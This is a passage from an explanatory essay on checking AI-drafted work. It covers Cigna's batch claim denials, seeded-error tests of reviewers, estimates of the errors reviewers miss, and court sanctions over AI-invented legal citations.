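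The council should record what happens after each refusal. If managers overrule every refusal, either the grounds are trivial or the managers aren't listening. If every refusal turns out to be justified, people may be refusing only when they are certain and keeping weaker doubts to themselves. The council should also check whether a colleague signed the same statement soon afterwards, and look at the refuser's next appraisal.

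### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

An extremely short time per item can be enough to show that the arrangement isn't working. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal records from Cigna, a large US health insurer. Many states require an insurer's doctors to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna had a list, called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis), of the tests and treatments it accepted for each illness. Software picked out claims that didn't match the list, and Cigna's doctors signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

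One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Spending five minutes on each file would have taken her about five years of full-time work.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that the reviews happened after treatment, so nobody went without care. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. He defended the system as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to deny.

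Muney's defence is the best innocent explanation. If the list was medically sound, his team made the important decisions when they wrote it, and reading each file would have added little. The 1.2-second figure doesn't prove that any particular denial was wrong.

An average of 1.2 seconds per claim rules out individual review of nearly all the claims. Even if the doctors read some files carefully and clicked through the rest, they spent only 100 hours on 300,000 claims, which is enough for 1,200 five-minute reviews, or 0.4% of the total. Yet patients received letters signed by a doctor saying that their treatment was not medically necessary. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor himself, got one about a $350 blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside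 reviewer found that it had been necessary.

Cigna would have learned of few such mistakes, because it expected only 5% of patients to appeal. After the investigation, Congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers wrote to Cigna about denials with a reversal rate of about 80%, ProPublica later reported, but those were denials of requests to approve treatment in advance, not of PxDx claims. Even a reversal rate for PxDx would cover only the denials that patients appealed. If 50 of 1,000 patients appeal and 40 win, the insurer knows of 40 wrong denials, but nobody has checked the other 950.

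An organisation using AI can easily recreate this arrangement by giving reviewers a screen with 50 recommendations already ticked and one button to approve them all. Batch approval is harder to defend for a language model than it was for PxDx. A doctor could read Cigna's list once and know how the software would treat every claim, which isn't possible with a language model.

A batch signature can still be honest if the signer checks a random sample and certifies only that check. An organisation can also let software approve payments by itself but require a person to open the file before refusing one. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programmes, use software to block wrongly coded claims automatically, but that software doesn't reject claims on medical grounds.

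### Planting errors

A very short review time proves that nobody checked the work, but reviewers can spend a long time and still miss mistakes. Staff who know that managers are timing them can also leave a document open without reading it. A better test is to plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports test X-ray screeners this way, with software that adds images of weapons to pictures of real luggage.

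Suppose the council plants 20 errors in a batch of AI-drafted reports. Its reviewers find 13 of them, a detection rate of 65%. They also find 26 errors that nobody planted. If they catch real errors at the same rate, those 26 are 65% of the real errors, and the total is

> 26 / 0.65 = 40

About 40 real errors existed, so the reviewers missed about 14.

Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 41% to 85%. At 85%, the reports contained about 31 real errors and the reviewers missed five. At 41%, they contained about 63 and the reviewers missed 37. Even this range is too narrow, because it ignores the effect of chance on how many real errors the reviewers found. If the council planted 100 errors over a year and reviewers found 65, the interval would shrink to about 55% to 74%.

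The calculation depends above all on the planted errors being as hard to find as the real ones. If reviewers caught 65% of the planted errors but only 40% of the real ones, they missed 39 of the 65 real errors in the reports.

It is better to plant mistakes that AI systems have made in similar work than to make up errors, because people tend to make up ones they would notice themselves. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, took five kinds of citation error from real court cases and planted them in extracts from appeal briefs filed before 2022, which were unlikely to contain AI errors already. When they invented a citation, they changed it everywhere in the brief so that a checker couldn't catch it just by spotting an inconsistency. They were testing AI checkers, but the same precautions suit a test of people. The kind of error also matters. OpenAI's GPT-5,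 with search tools, caught 84.4% of the errors overall but only 52.8% of the wrong page references.

The errors AI systems make also change. In February 2026, a federal appeals court observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Demir (2026) reports in *Commit or Abstain?* that in 933 of 2,203 court matters involving AI errors, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it doesn't support. A law firm that planted only invented cases would overestimate how well its checks work.

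The mix of errors can mislead even when each kind is realistic. Suppose half of the council's 20 planted errors were wrong figures, and reviewers found nine of those ten. The others were misread sources, and they found only four. If the 26 real errors they found were 12 wrong figures and 14 misread sources, a better estimate is

> 12 / 0.9 + 14 / 0.4 ≈ 48

so they missed about 22 errors, not 14.

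The reviewers also have to work as they normally would during the test. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered pictures for tools missed 7% of them when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. If the council plants an error on every page, reviewers will become more alert and the detection rate will look better than it is. The council should therefore spread a few errors over many reports, and tell staff that it runs such tests but not when. It should also count false alarms, because a reviewer who flags every sentence will find all 20 errors.

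Planted errors must not get into released work. The simplest precaution is to test reviewers on copies of old reports that have already gone out. If the council wants to test current work, it can take these steps:

1. The organiser saves a clean original and plants the errors in a separate copy, which the publishing system will not accept.
2. The organiser gives a numbered list of the planted errors to a second person, who isn't reviewing the report.
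3. When reviewers find a real error, the organiser corrects it by hand in the clean original.
4. Before release, the second person compares the final version with the clean original using software, and confirms that every error on the list is absent.

The council shouldn't plant errors in work that takes effect as soon as a reviewer approves it, such as a payment or a prescription, unless software reliably intercepts the errors.

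An organisation that doesn't want to plant errors can have two people check the same report separately. Suppose one finds 20 errors and the other finds 18, with 12 on both lists. The second person has found 12 of the first person's 20, or 60%. If the second person also found 60% of all the errors in the report, the total is 18 / 0.6 = 30. Together the two people have found 26 different errors, which leaves four they missed. The true total is probably higher, because both people are likely to miss the errors that are hardest to spot.

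### Whether sanctions reduce errors

A manager who gets a poor detection rate may want to threaten the reviewers with penalties. Courts have been penalising lawyers over AI-invented material since 2023, and the best-known record of the cases is Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes decisions in which a court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. As an exception, it also includes some decisions where nobody confirmed that the party had used AI.

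On 10 October 2026 the database contained 2,184 cases worldwide, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. Vaquill downloaded the database and counted the US decisions involving a lawyer. There were 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 so far in 2026. People representing themselves accounted for another 885 US decisions. Demir's slightly higher worldwide total of 2,203 includes 1,264 cases from 2026.

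Vaquill found that 116 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers recorded a professional sanction, and 158 recorded a penalty or award of more than a dollar. The median penalty or award was $3,000.

It is tempting to conclude that sanctions don't work. But the number of recorded cases depends on three things:

> recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share with invented material × share of those that someone detects and reports

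Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted documents in one year, 2% contain invented material, and 5% of those reach the database. The database gains ten cases. The next year lawyers file 50,000, 1% contain invented material, and 20% of those reach the database, which gains 100 cases. The yearly count has risen tenfold even though the lawyers' error rate has halved.

These numbers are invented, but AI use, detection and reporting have all probably risen. The Decoder describes a study of court documents from people representing themselves. Detection software, which may make mistakes, flagged 1.0% of the documents as AI-written in 2023 and 18.0% in early 2026. Nearly 70% of lawyers surveyed for Bloomberg Law's *Paying Hidden ‘AI Tax’ May Help Lawyers Stop the Slop* (2025) said they used AI in legal research. Each document may also contain more possible errors, since Liu, Stammbach and Henderson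 found that, among ChatGPT models released from 2023 to 2025, newer ones put more citations in each document.

Opposing lawyers now have more reason to look for errors because, as Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) explains, they have learned to ask for their costs. In one Illinois case, a firm and its partner had to pay $59,500 to the firm that found the fake citations. Charlotin was adding two or three cases a day to his database in September 2025 and five or six by December. Members of the public send him cases, so he receives more as the database becomes better known. Many others never reach it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025) points out that most US cases are in state trial courts, whose opinions rarely appear in the main legal databases.

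Some judges think light penalties have failed. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) quotes a federal appeals court's view that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate". It also describes a lawyer whom a federal court in Colorado fined in July 2025 over nearly thirty defective citations, and again in May 2026 over another wrong one. But judges don't see the lawyers who read about a fine and checked their citations as a result, so they can't tell from their own cases how often fines deter.

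Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 US cases from the database and found five lawyers who appeared in more than one. One of them appeared in four within 30 days, so the first sanction had little time to change that lawyer's behavior. About 90% of the firms were solo practices or had 25 or fewer lawyers. Pfefferkorn points to heavy caseloads and a lack of support. If she is right, a fine gives these lawyers a stronger reason to check their filings without giving them more time to do it.

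Researchers could learn more by counting errors in filings than by counting court decisions. They could randomly sample lawyers' filings from the six months before and after Florida's rule on citations took effect on 15 June 2026, and do the same for a similar state that didn't change its rules. People who didn't know the date or state of each filing would look up every citation. If the share of filings with an invented authority fell from 3% to 2% in Florida but rose from 3% to 3.5% in the other state, the best estimate of the rule's effect would be a reduction of 1.5 percentage points.

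The study would need roughly 3,800 filings from each period to distinguish 3% from 2% reliably within one state. Researchers should separate the Florida circuits that already had their own AI rules from the rest of the analysis, since less changed there. According to Demir, Texas has proposed a similar rule for signers and California's state bar has proposed one for lawyers, so researchers could collect the "before" samples in both states now.

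This would test a new certification rule, which isn't quite the same as testing penalties. To test penalties, researchers could compare filings from courts that fine heavily with filings from courts that mostly issue warnings, before and after the first large fine. Until someone does this, nobody knows how much personal sanctions reduce errors. An organisation can run a small version by giving reviewers more time in one department and stricter penalties in another, then comparing how the two departments do on seeded tests.

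### When to change the arrangement

The council should add reviewers if the test shows that the existing ones can find errors but have too much to check. One sign is a detection rate that is high for the first reports of the day and low for the last. A second reviewer who caught 65% of the 14 errors the first one missed would leave about five undetected. But the council should test the two together before relying on that figure, in case they miss the same errors.

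The certification should be narrower if reviewers catch some kinds of error well and others poorly. Reviewers who catch nine in ten wrong figures but only four in ten misread sources can reasonably certify the figures, but they shouldn't certify the sources until they have a better way to check them. The certification should also be narrower if people keep refusing to sign the same statement for the same reason.

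The council should stop using the system for a task if the errors that still get through are too harmful. Suppose the system misreads ten of 600 gas certificates and reviewers catch nine of the mistakes. One family still has an unchecked boiler. The council might reasonably go back to having the engineers enter each flat number themselves, provided they make fewer mistakes. It should also stop if checking the AI's work properly takes longer than doing the work without it.

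It should set these limits before running the test, because a manager who wants to keep the system could easily decide afterward that 65% is good enough.
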